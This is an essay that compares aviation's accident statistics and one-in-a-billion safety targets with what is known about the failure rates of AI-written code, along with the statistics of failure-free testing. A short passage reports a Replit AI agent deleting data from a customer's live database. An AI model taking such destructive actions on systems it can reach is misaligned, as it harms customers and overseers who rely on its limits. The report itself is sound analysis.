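Suppose the world's airlines make 30 million flights a year with three fatal accidents, a rate of 0.1 per million flights. A new type of aircraft enters service and makes 100,000 flights in its first year. Its true rate is 5 per million, 50 times that of the rest.

On average, the new type would add half an accident a year, raising the overall rate from 0.10 to about 0.12 per million. Normal year-to-year variation is much larger. The new type would also have about a 61 per cent chance of getting through its first year without a fatal accident, in which case the overall rate would fall slightly. Somebody would see the problem only by counting the new type separately and waiting long enough. The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes within five months while the worldwide averages stayed low.

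After the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, new airlines began to fly jets alongside the established ones. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* found that the death risk per flight in 1979–86 was twelve times as high on the new airlines as on the established ones. Average safety still improved over the period, but the new airlines reduced the improvement in domestic jet safety by nearly half. Most of them had perfect records, so checking one company's history would usually not have revealed the higher risk.

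Accident rates also vary by region. IATA's 2025 rate was 7.86 accidents per million flights for African airlines and 0.16 for North Asian airlines, compared with a world average of 1.32. The African rate was based on only seven accidents, but the region's five-year average was even higher, at 9.37.

A company that adds AI-written code to an old and stable product is in a similar position. If the new code handles 1 per cent of requests and fails ten times as often as the old code, the product's overall failure rate rises by only 9 per cent. To notice that the new code is less reliable, the company would need to count requests and failures separately for the old and new code.

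### Where one in a billion comes from

Regulators set safety targets for a design before it has a safety record of its own. For the most critical failures in an airliner, the target is at most one in a billion per flight hour, a figure that comes from a short calculation.

1. Historically, the probability of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes was about one per million flight hours.
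2. Failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10 per cent of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally gives each of them one per billion hours.

Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives the first two figures in its account of the European rules, and the International Federation of Airworthiness gives the last step. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of faults causes it. The allowance can be divided among failure conditions because the chance that at least one of several rare events occurs is close to the sum of their individual chances. For 100 conditions at one in a billion each, the total is about one in 10 million.

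Accident data support the 10 per cent share fairly well. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) cites US government figures for 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators had identified. Design or system failures caused 12.5 per cent of them, and human error caused 71.7 per cent. Using 12.5 per cent instead of 10 would change the target only from 1 to 1.25 in a billion.

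The number of failure conditions is much less certain, since 100 is an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, each would need a limit of one in 10 billion to keep the total the same. A tenfold error like this would matter more than any plausible error in the accident share. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has never treated the numbers as enough by themselves. Its 1988 circular describes such calculations as support for experienced engineering judgement.

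Littlewood and Strigini assess whether the target is excessive by considering a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about nine hours a day for 30 years, or roughly 100 million hours in total. At a rate of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of failures from a single failure condition is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures in its lifetime.

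Airliners do better than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. At that rate, the 78.3 million hours of jet flight that Boeing counts for 2025 would have included nearly eight such accidents. Boeing recorded three fatal accidents from all causes, or four with the Air India crash. One year is weak evidence, but it suggests that most systems fail much less often than their limits allow.

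A calculated probability can also be badly wrong. Albright recalls that NASA put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle at one in 100,000, while engineers on the booster programme thought it was closer to one in 100. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite for the billion-hour target explicitly excludes software faults, although people often quote the target as a standard for aircraft software. The arithmetic was designed for parts whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Whether anyone could test software to that level is a separate question.

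### The severity classes

The limit of one in a billion applies only to the worst failures. The FAA amended its rules for large aeroplanes in August 2024, effective that September (FAA, 2024). It and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now use the same scale.

| Class | Effect | How rare it must be | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken reading light | No requirement | None |
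| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work for the crew, with possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

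From "minor" upwards, each class of failure must be 100 times rarer than the one before. The limits are averages over a flight, so the problem of exposure arises again. If a failure matters only at landing, a limit of one in a billion per hour allows ten times as many failures per landing on a ten-hour flight as on a one-hour flight.

Besides a low probability of catastrophe, the rules require that no single failure can cause one, however unlikely an engineer calculates that failure to be. This protects against a mistake in the calculation, because a second failure would still have to happen before anyone died.

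The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts emergency lighting and escape aids such as evacuation slides from the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much to calculate the chance of each scenario. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

### A severity scale for AI-written software

No comparable scale exists for AI-written software as a whole. An illustrative one might look like this.

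| Class | Example | What to count failures against |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | A button appears in the wrong place | Screens displayed |
| Minor | A report fails to download, and the user has to try again | Downloads |
| Major | A shop charges 5,000 customers twice, and its staff spend a week on refunds | Payments |
| Hazardous | A clinic's program loses allergy warnings, and several patients become seriously ill | Prescriptions |
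| Catastrophic | A dose program displays lethal doses, and patients die | Doses displayed |

Aviation grades a failure by its effect, and this is the most useful feature to borrow. If an AI confuses pounds with kilograms, the mistake is probably small in a program that calculates postage, but it can kill a child in the pharmacy program. A team therefore cannot grade a fault from the code alone and needs to know what the program will be used for.

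The principle that more severe failures must be rarer also applies to AI-written software. A company could accept a misplaced button on one screen in 100, but should not accept a lethal dose at anything like that rate. A single "bug rate" for AI-written code counts both kinds of failure together. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is also useful, and a hospital can apply it without calculating probabilities. For example, it could require a second, separately designed check to accept each dose before it reaches a patient.

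Aviation's numerical limits do not carry over to other fields, because they come from its accident history, flight hours and an assumed 100 failure conditions. The method can still work where the right records exist. Suppose pharmacists calculating by hand make a dangerous error once in 100,000 orders, and a hospital decides that software should be ten times better. The limit for the whole program is then one in a million orders. If engineers identify 20 ways in which the program could display a dangerous dose, each gets a limit of one in 20 million. At 2,000 orders a day, the hospital could still expect a dangerous dose about every 16 months, so it might well keep a second check.

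The scale is also harder to use for software because the author of general-purpose code may not know who will use it, whereas an aircraft designer knows that the product will carry people. A function that rounds numbers could end up in a game or an insulin pump. Somebody therefore has to assign the class based on the finished product, and assign it again whenever the code moves to a new one.

Software can also do a little harm to a very large number of people. If a fault delays a million users by ten minutes each, it wastes about 19 years of human time. Aviation's classes mainly describe what happens to one aircraft and the people near it. A scale for software would need separate rules for the number of people affected and for harms that physically injure nobody, such as stolen money or leaked medical records.

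### An absolute target or "at least as good as what it replaces"

The limit of one in a billion is an absolute target, since it does not depend on how the alternatives perform. Under a comparative standard, a new system only has to be at least as good as the old one. Many people would judge AI-written code this way and accept it once it fails no more often than code written by humans.

There is a good argument for comparing a system with what it would replace, because an absolute safety target can do harm if it leaves people with something worse while they wait. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be fairly prone to failure, so even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. Suppose surgeons fail once in 200 operations and a robot fails once in 500. A regulator who insisted on one failure in 10,000 would keep the robot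 out, and every 10,000 operations would then have 30 more failures than if the robot had been allowed.

Aviation's own target is implicitly comparative, because it was derived from the accident record of earlier aircraft and essentially requires new designs to be no worse. Regulators have also set explicitly comparative goals. In the late 1990s the FAA aimed to cut the fatality rate on scheduled US passenger flights by 80 per cent from its 1994–96 level by 2007. Barnett (2019) found that the death risk per flight in 2007–15 was 95 per cent lower than in the base period, and the risk per boarding was 98 per cent lower. A comparative standard can therefore require a large improvement, if someone has measured the starting point.

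Aviation drew its safety targets from measured accident rates, but often nobody has measured the failure rate of the people or code that new software would replace. A hospital may not know how often its pharmacists make mistakes, and a company may never have recorded how often its human-written code failed. The choice of comparison also matters, because "human-written" code includes both a hurried beginner's work and code that two experts have reviewed. Some programs replace nothing, so they have no earlier failure rate to match.

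Growth is a more serious problem. If airlines today were only as safe as in 1968–77, when one boarding in 350,000 ended in death, about 14,000 of their five billion passengers would die each year. In 2025 the actual number was 387. Flying became acceptable on its present scale partly because the risk fell as traffic grew. AI makes code much cheaper to produce, so the number of programs and changes is growing quickly. If AI-written changes fail as often as human ones but there are ten times as many, users will face roughly ten times as many failures.

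Two systems with the same average error rate can also fail in different ways. Pharmacists make different mistakes on different days, and a colleague may catch them, but a faulty program can give the same wrong dose in every hospital that uses it. Even if the program and the pharmacists have the same error rate over ten years, the program may be worse, because its errors could all occur in one week and overwhelm the people who would normally correct them.

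Comparison with an existing system is the right test for whether to replace it, as long as the comparison covers the total number of failures and their severity as well as the rate. An absolute limit is better for deciding whether the new system is safe enough to leave alone. Suppose 5,000 hospitals adopt the dose program that makes one dangerous error in a million orders, and each handles 2,000 orders a day. Together they would have about 3,650 dangerous errors a year, compared with 36,500 by hand. They should adopt the program but keep working to reduce its errors.

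## What is known about the failure rate of AI-written software

Either standard, comparative or absolute, requires knowing how often AI-written software fails. Researchers and companies have published many figures since 2025, but the figures disagree, and most measure something other than failures. In some studies, AI-written changes need repairs about one and a half times as often as human-written ones, while in others people undo AI-written changes less often than human-written ones.

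### What a usable rate would need

Airlines can have an accident rate because crashes are hard to miss, flights are counted, and it is clear which aircraft crashed. To get a similar rate for software, people have to set up their own ways to detect failures, count uses, and identify which program failed.

Measuring a failure rate requires deciding what counts as a failure. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has long used the change failure rate, which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) describes as failed deployments compared with all deployments. (A deployment puts a new version of a program into use.) In 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of a problem in the live product. Both measures depend on the team noticing the problem, so neither would change if a pharmacy's dose program doubled a dose and nobody realised.

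The choice of exposure can reverse the result. Suppose a team starts using AI to write code, and each bad change causes one failure.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of changes that cause a failure | 2% | 1.2% |
| Failures per month | 20 | 36 |
| Releases per month | 100 | 100 |
| Failures per 100 releases | 20 | 36 |
| Average time between failures | 36 hours | 20 hours |

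The team has 40 per cent fewer failures per change, but its users see failures almost twice as often because the team makes many more changes.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made between January 2024 and April 2026 at a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By the end of the period, the monthly number of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, and the share that reversed an earlier change had fallen slightly. The estimated number of reversals per developer rose by 40 per cent, but pull requests per developer rose by 80 per cent, so reversals per pull request fell by about 22 per cent.

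He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall, but it is unclear from the data whether they fixed old faults or new ones. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

AI-written and human-written code are also hard to compare fairly, because AI and people tend to do different work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which covers the top 1,000 GitHub projects, reports that AI code is concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still write most of the core logic. If core logic is harder to get right, a simple comparison of failure rates will make people look less reliable than they are.

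Comparisons of failure rates also need to account for the size of each change. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) found that AI agents' pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks were about four times as large as human ones. If both kinds of pull request failed equally often, the agents' code would have about a quarter as many failures per line.

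### Telling AI-written code from human-written code

Unlike an airliner, which has a registration number, code may carry no sign of who wrote it. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories, which store each project's code and history. In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 28,154 commits, or saved changes, made by Claude Code's account. When they also searched for the signatures that the tool leaves in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, of which the account alone had revealed 3.3 per cent. Even the larger total is a minimum, because some AI-written code carries no mark.

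Whether researchers study pull requests or commits also affects which AI tools they cover. AIDev, a large public dataset of pull requests, has 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code. Among commits, Claude Code has more than Codex, for which Khosravani and Mockus found only 843. Several of the main studies of AI-written code draw on AIDev, so they contain very little of Claude Code's work. The mix of work from a single tool can also differ between the two sources. Of the changes by the coding agent Devin that had a recognisable type, 45 per cent of the pull requests added features, compared with 21 per cent of the commits.

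The "human" group has the opposite problem, because it includes some AI-written changes. Barrak and colleagues took infrastructure pull requests that appeared to come from people, removed those from ordinary automation bots, and found traces of AI agents in 12.3 per cent of the rest. Suppose AI-written changes fail 4 per cent of the time and human ones 2 per cent. If 12.3 per cent of the supposedly human changes are AI-written, that group's measured failure rate is about 2.25 per cent, and AI-written changes appear to fail 1.8 times as often as human ones instead of twice as often. If half are AI-written, the ratio falls to 1.3. The same mixing would also make any advantage for AI look smaller.

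Better detection of AI-written code will not keep the comparison with human-written code useful for long. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label by April 2026. The remaining tenth may be unusual work that nobody wanted to give to an AI, which would make it a poor baseline. Records from before 2024 avoid this problem, but the products, workload and reviewing were all different then.

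### Repairs and reversals after a change is accepted

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) comes closest to giving a failure rate per change. The researchers searched for pull requests that repaired earlier ones, which popular open-source projects had merged in roughly the first half of 2025. A candidate repair had to follow within 30 days in the same project, be labelled a fix, and change at least one of the same files. About 21 per cent of AI changes and 15 per cent of human changes had a candidate, but many candidates changed the same file without repairing the earlier change. The researchers then used a language model, which they had checked against human judgements, to identify the candidates that fixed the earlier change. When rechecked, 90 per cent of the fixes it had identified were genuine.

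In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) used later data, from May 2025 to May 2026, to track when and why people changed individual lines of code in 182 projects. The table shows both studies alongside the reversal rates that Khosravani and Mockus calculated for three AI tools.

| What the researchers counted | AI-written | Human-written | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
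| Merged pull requests that needed a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Lines that a bug fix changed within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% | Xia and Miller |
| Commits that somebody reversed: Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Commits that somebody reversed: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Commits that somebody reversed: OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | Khosravani and Mockus |

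The first row is based on 74 fixes to 2,012 AI-written changes and 95 fixes to 4,063 human-written ones. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes only within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39. So AI-written changes probably needed more fixes, but the odds could be anywhere from slightly higher to more than double.

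Part of the gap may come from how people work with agents. For AI changes, 69.6 per cent of repairs came from the same agent that made the original change. A person who notices a mistake in their own code will often correct it before asking for approval, whereas someone using an agent may merge the first version and then have the agent fix it. The repair then appears as a separate pull request, although the final code may be equally good.

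Xia and Miller found no clear difference in how often people changed AI and human lines overall, but people made corrective changes to AI lines at a 49 per cent higher rate. The maintenance burden from AI code also tended to be roughly 6 per cent heavier for every additional ten percentage points of a project's pull requests merged without review.

Other methods give results more favourable to AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs, and reports that AI pull requests were slightly less likely than human ones to contain such a commit. Khosravani and Mockus used a rougher version, which identifies the last commit to change a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code made that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of all commits. This method has a weakness here, because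 people have had less time to find the bugs in a new file full of AI code.

Some of the disagreement is about measurement rather than code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways. When each line counted as independent evidence, people appeared to modify code by the AI agent Devin sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. But lines are not independent, because a developer who deletes a 5,000-line file is making a single decision. Once the analyses allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, no more than random labels would produce. Code from agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code.

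Rahman and colleagues also reran Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no significant overall difference, but the result on corrective changes depended on how they classified the reason for each line change. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another. Xia and Miller relied mainly on rules and used a language model for unclear cases. Their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits, but the 49 per cent figure is still less reliable than the 3.68 and 2.34 per cent in the table's first row, for which researchers checked whether each fix addressed the change in question.

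Nobody has shown a tenfold gap between AI-written and human-written software in either direction. For the AI tools of 2025 and early 2026, the evidence best fits a modest disadvantage in bug fixes, though the disadvantage varied a lot between projects and tools.

### Security flaws and other warnings

Researchers can also look for faults without waiting for anyone to repair them. Static analysis tools read code without running it and flag suspicious patterns. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran such tools on the code before and after each of 302,579 AI-written commits to separate new problems from old ones.

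The researchers found at least one new problem in 9.1 per cent of the commits. Of these problems, 89.3 per cent were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Only about 0.5 per cent of commits introduced a likely error in how the program runs, and about 1.7 per cent introduced a possible security weakness. The researchers checked a sample of the warnings by hand and found that about 14 per cent were false alarms. Nearly 23 per cent of the problems they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. The dataset contains only AI commits, so we cannot tell from it whether people would have done better.

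Studies with a human comparison again give mixed results. Xia and Miller found 14 per cent more security warnings per line of code in AI contributions than in human ones, and 51 per cent more of the most severe kind per line. Barrak and colleagues matched 2,645 pairs of AI and human pull requests from the same projects, usually made within days of each other, and found almost no difference: 10.4 per cent of the AI requests and 10.3 per cent of the human ones introduced a questionable infrastructure setting, such as an oversized server. The risk from these settings is mostly wasted money and energy, so the result is only weak evidence about security.

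An older study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), found no identifiable security flaw in 87.9 per cent of 7,703 files credited to AI tools. More than 90 per cent of the files came from ChatGPT, so the result is a poor guide to agents that run their own tests.

Flaws that repeat across projects may matter more than the average failure rate. *AI Code in the Wild* describes nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects, apparently written with the same models. An attacker who learns to exploit the flaw in one project can try the same attack on the others.

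A checker's warning is evidence of a possible fault, but a result with no warnings is only weak evidence that the code has no faults. No general-purpose checker would flag the pharmacy program for treating every weight as kilograms, because the code is cleanly written.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

Automated tests are an easy way to define failure, and many headline scores for AI coding rely on them. METR (2026) checked that definition by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that grades solutions by running tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

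The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The adjustment was necessary because they approved only 68 per cent of 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. Some of the AI patches had poor style or ignored a project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, which means that the tests had missed a real fault.

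The study shows that a failure rate based on automated tests alone will be too low, by an amount that depends on the tests. It does not establish that half of AI code is bad. Each AI had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR says better prompting could probably solve many of the problems.

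Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 AI-written bug fixes that projects had merged, and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of good code. Most of the new problems they found were code smells. Bugs were less common but often severe.

### Surveys and vendors' figures

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed software professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 about how their organisations perform. Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption was still associated with less stable software delivery, and explained that a larger volume of changes can cause problems when testing is weak and feedback is slow.

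This is an association between survey answers, and it can't be directly converted into a number of failures. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the report measures effects in standard deviations from the mean. A team whose stability is a tenth of a standard deviation worse might have one more failed deployment a year or one more a day, depending on how widely teams differ.

Companies that sell products to software teams publish more dramatic numbers. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81 per cent said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*).

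That percentage is compatible with almost any failure rate unless we know how many AI-written changes the companies made. An 81 per cent chance of at least one incident in those six months would imply about one incident per 3,600 changes if every company had made 6,000 AI-written changes, and about one per 361,000 if every company had made 600,000. The survey also let respondents judge whether an incident was "linked" to AI, and it covered companies with complex, critical systems, where incidents are more likely to be noticed and remembered.

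Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, counted events rather than opinions. Its 2026 report draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers and gives a 242.7 per cent increase in production incidents per merged pull request, which is more than a tripling. The company's summary gives no starting rate, so the increase could be from 1 to 3.4 incidents per 100,000 pull requests or from 1 to 3.4 per 100. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) also points out that the ratio does not trace incidents to particular changes, so an incident in ten-year-old human code counts the same as one in code that an AI wrote last week.

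### Replit, Amazon and two small bugs

The best-known incidents are poor examples of AI-written software failing. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build programs by describing them, deleted data from a customer's live database. *AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) summarises the company's statement, in which Replit acknowledged the deletion and said it had not sufficiently separated development data from the live application's data. The company restored the data and afterwards separated the two databases by default.

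No one disputes AI's part in this case, but the agent did the damage by acting on a database, and no program it had written failed in use. In the aviation comparison, the agent corresponds to the pilot.

Amazon disputes part of the press coverage of its outages. According to Hall, press reports linked an AI coding tool to an interruption of Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending. Amazon says the cause was misconfigured access controls. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a tool with too much access can do damage that a properly restricted one could not, but someone tabulating causes would classify them differently. In separate incidents at Amazon's retail business, the company says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

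According to the published explanation, a much wider disruption of Amazon's cloud in October 2025 happened because two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of an important database service, and had nothing to do with AI-written code. People may easily assume that AI caused an outage at a company that uses a lot of it, so a count based on press coverage would include many such mistakes.

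Less famous cases are better evidence about the code itself. Liu and colleagues describe how GitHub Copilot, while editing a test program for Intel's depth cameras, replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program crashed when it reached that line, and more than three weeks passed before a maintainer fixed it. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting data from websites, Devin added a function call that used an undefined variable, "cache". Any request that reached the call would fail, and the fault stayed in the code for 42 days.

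In both cases the public history records which AI wrote the line, what was wrong with it and when someone fixed it, but not how many people ran the code before then. Even these well-documented faults therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Whether any of these figures can stand beside an accident rate

None of these figures can be compared with the airlines' accident rate. The strongest candidate is the 3.68 per cent of AI-written pull requests that needed a verified fix within a month. Comparing it with the airlines' one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights would make an AI-written change seem about 177,000 times as dangerous as a flight. That result is meaningless because the 3.68 per cent includes fixes for trivial faults. The pull-request figure's closest equivalent in aviation would be the share of aircraft design changes that needed another change within 30 days.

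Converting the figure into something like an accident rate would require three more numbers: how often people used the faulty code before the repair, how often the fault then caused a failure, and how severe those failures were. Suppose two changes each contain a fault that causes a failure in one use in 1,000, and each is repaired after a week. The figure counts them equally, as one repaired change each. But the fault would be expected to cause 0.7 failures on a settings page that gets 100 visits a day, and 70,000 on the login page of a service with 10 million logins a day.

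Open-source projects rarely have failure rates for their software, because other people run it on their own machines. Companies that run their own services often have them. A payment company, for example, could record every transaction, note which version of the code handled it, and grade each failure by the money lost. If it also recorded which parts of the code an AI had drafted when those parts were written, it could publish failures per million payments for AI-written and human-written code of the same age and purpose.

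Such a figure would apply to one product and would soon be out of date. The newest code in the repository studies dates from May 2026, and the models that wrote it already have successors. An airliner's accident record, by contrast, covers a design that will still be flying in much the same form ten years later.

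## How much a record without failures can prove

Many programs have no recorded failures. For these, it is better to work out how high the true failure rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. Dividing zero failures by the number of uses gives a rate of zero, which is usually too low.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs an AI-written program 3,000 times, on inputs picked at random from real use, and sees no failures. Let p be the chance that the program fails on any run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible p to be the value that gives a clean record a 5 per cent chance.

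1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees n runs without a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program's failure probability is below about 3/n. For 3,000 runs, the limit is one in 1,000, because a program that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure.

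A program with this record could still give a hospital pharmacy that handles 2,000 orders a day two wrong doses every day. But one in 1,000 is only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the program may be perfect. The 95 per cent means that if a tester applied this method to many programs with failure rates of at least one in 1,000, at most about one in 20 would pass the test.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in a given number of hours, it must run for about 3 times that many hours without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the multiplier is about 4.6. At either level, showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the requirements for software in safety equipment. Its strictest example, fewer than one failure in 100 million hours,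 takes 300 million hours without a failure at 95 per cent confidence and 460 million at 99 per cent.

A single failure raises the 3 in the limit to about 4.7, so a tester who saw one failure in 3,000 runs could claim only that the program fails less than once in about 630 runs.

### Testing for one failure in a billion missions

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing the most critical software would need. It considers a control program that reads its inputs and responds many times a second. Each input has a small chance p of causing a failure. If K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to 1 − e^(−Kpt).

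A program that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. For it to fail on only one mission in a billion, the chance of failure per input must be about 2.8 in a million billion. Such a program would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for that first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
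|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They noted that fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

One failure in a billion ten-hour missions is ten times stricter than aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour. But the table gives only the average wait for a failure. A single copy running for 1.14 million years without failing would support the claim with only 63 per cent confidence, and reaching 95 per cent would take three times as long. By the rule of three, supporting aviation's own limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years with one copy or 34 years with 10,000.

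In practice, engineers fix bugs as they test, so the program improves. Reliability growth models use the pattern of past failures to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of debugging. They fitted a line to the data on which each fix cut the failure probability by a factor of about four.

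If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But a tester would first have to find the 23rd bug, which would show up only once in about 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, that would take 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these estimates assume that a trend measured over a handful of bugs holds for failure rates billions of times lower.

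Butler and Finelli also rejected combining separately written versions of a program as a way to reach the target, because nobody could test for long enough to show that the versions fail independently.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. They showed that if the observer starts with no idea of the rate and a program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t).

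When t equals T, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of lasting another 9,000 hours is 10 per cent, and an observer can be 99 per cent sure only about the next ten hours or so. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without one.

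Littlewood and Strigini also show how slowly debugging improves reliability, using test records from a command and control system. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the times in seconds. The last column below is the extra testing time since the previous row divided by the resulting improvement.

| Failures found and fixed | Total testing (seconds) | Estimated average time to next failure (seconds) | Extra testing per second of improvement |
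|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | – |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 66 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 76 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 116 |

After more than 20 hours of testing and 130 failures, the program could be expected to run for about 18 minutes.

Testing brings diminishing returns because faults differ enormously in how often they cause errors. Testers tend to find the faults that cause errors most often first, and each later fault is harder to find and prevents fewer errors when fixed. A 1984 study of nine IBM software products found that, in every product, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. At most about 1 per cent of the faults were in the most troublesome group, where each caused an error about every 19 months.

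If a program has 1,000 faults that each appear once in 5,000 years of running, together they cause an error about every five years, and removing any one makes almost no difference. If 10,000 customers run the program all the time, each fault will appear somewhere about twice a year.

Fixes can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

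### Whether the test resembles real use

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs are typical of those the program will receive in use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical. In their example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that stops it from doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's records don't include this combination because ordinary users never enter it. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, despite a long record without failures on inputs that were otherwise the same.

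The pharmacy program from earlier, which treats every weight as kilograms, has the same problem. In a hospital where one weight in 10,000 is in pounds, it has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 orders without a failure. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below one in 1,000. In a hospital where one weight in 20 is in pounds, though, it would fail on one order in 20, which is 50 times that limit.

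Sometimes nobody thought to record the relevant condition. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The number of runs can be misleading too. If a tester repeats the same 30 inputs 100 times each, a deterministic program will give the same 30 answers every time. The 3,000 clean runs therefore count as only 30 separate tests, which support a limit of about one in ten on the failure rate. A program that keeps information between runs may pass thousands of short tests and then crash in its second week when its memory fills up. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore allow the calculation only if each run starts afresh, or if engineers can divide the program's operation into stretches that do.

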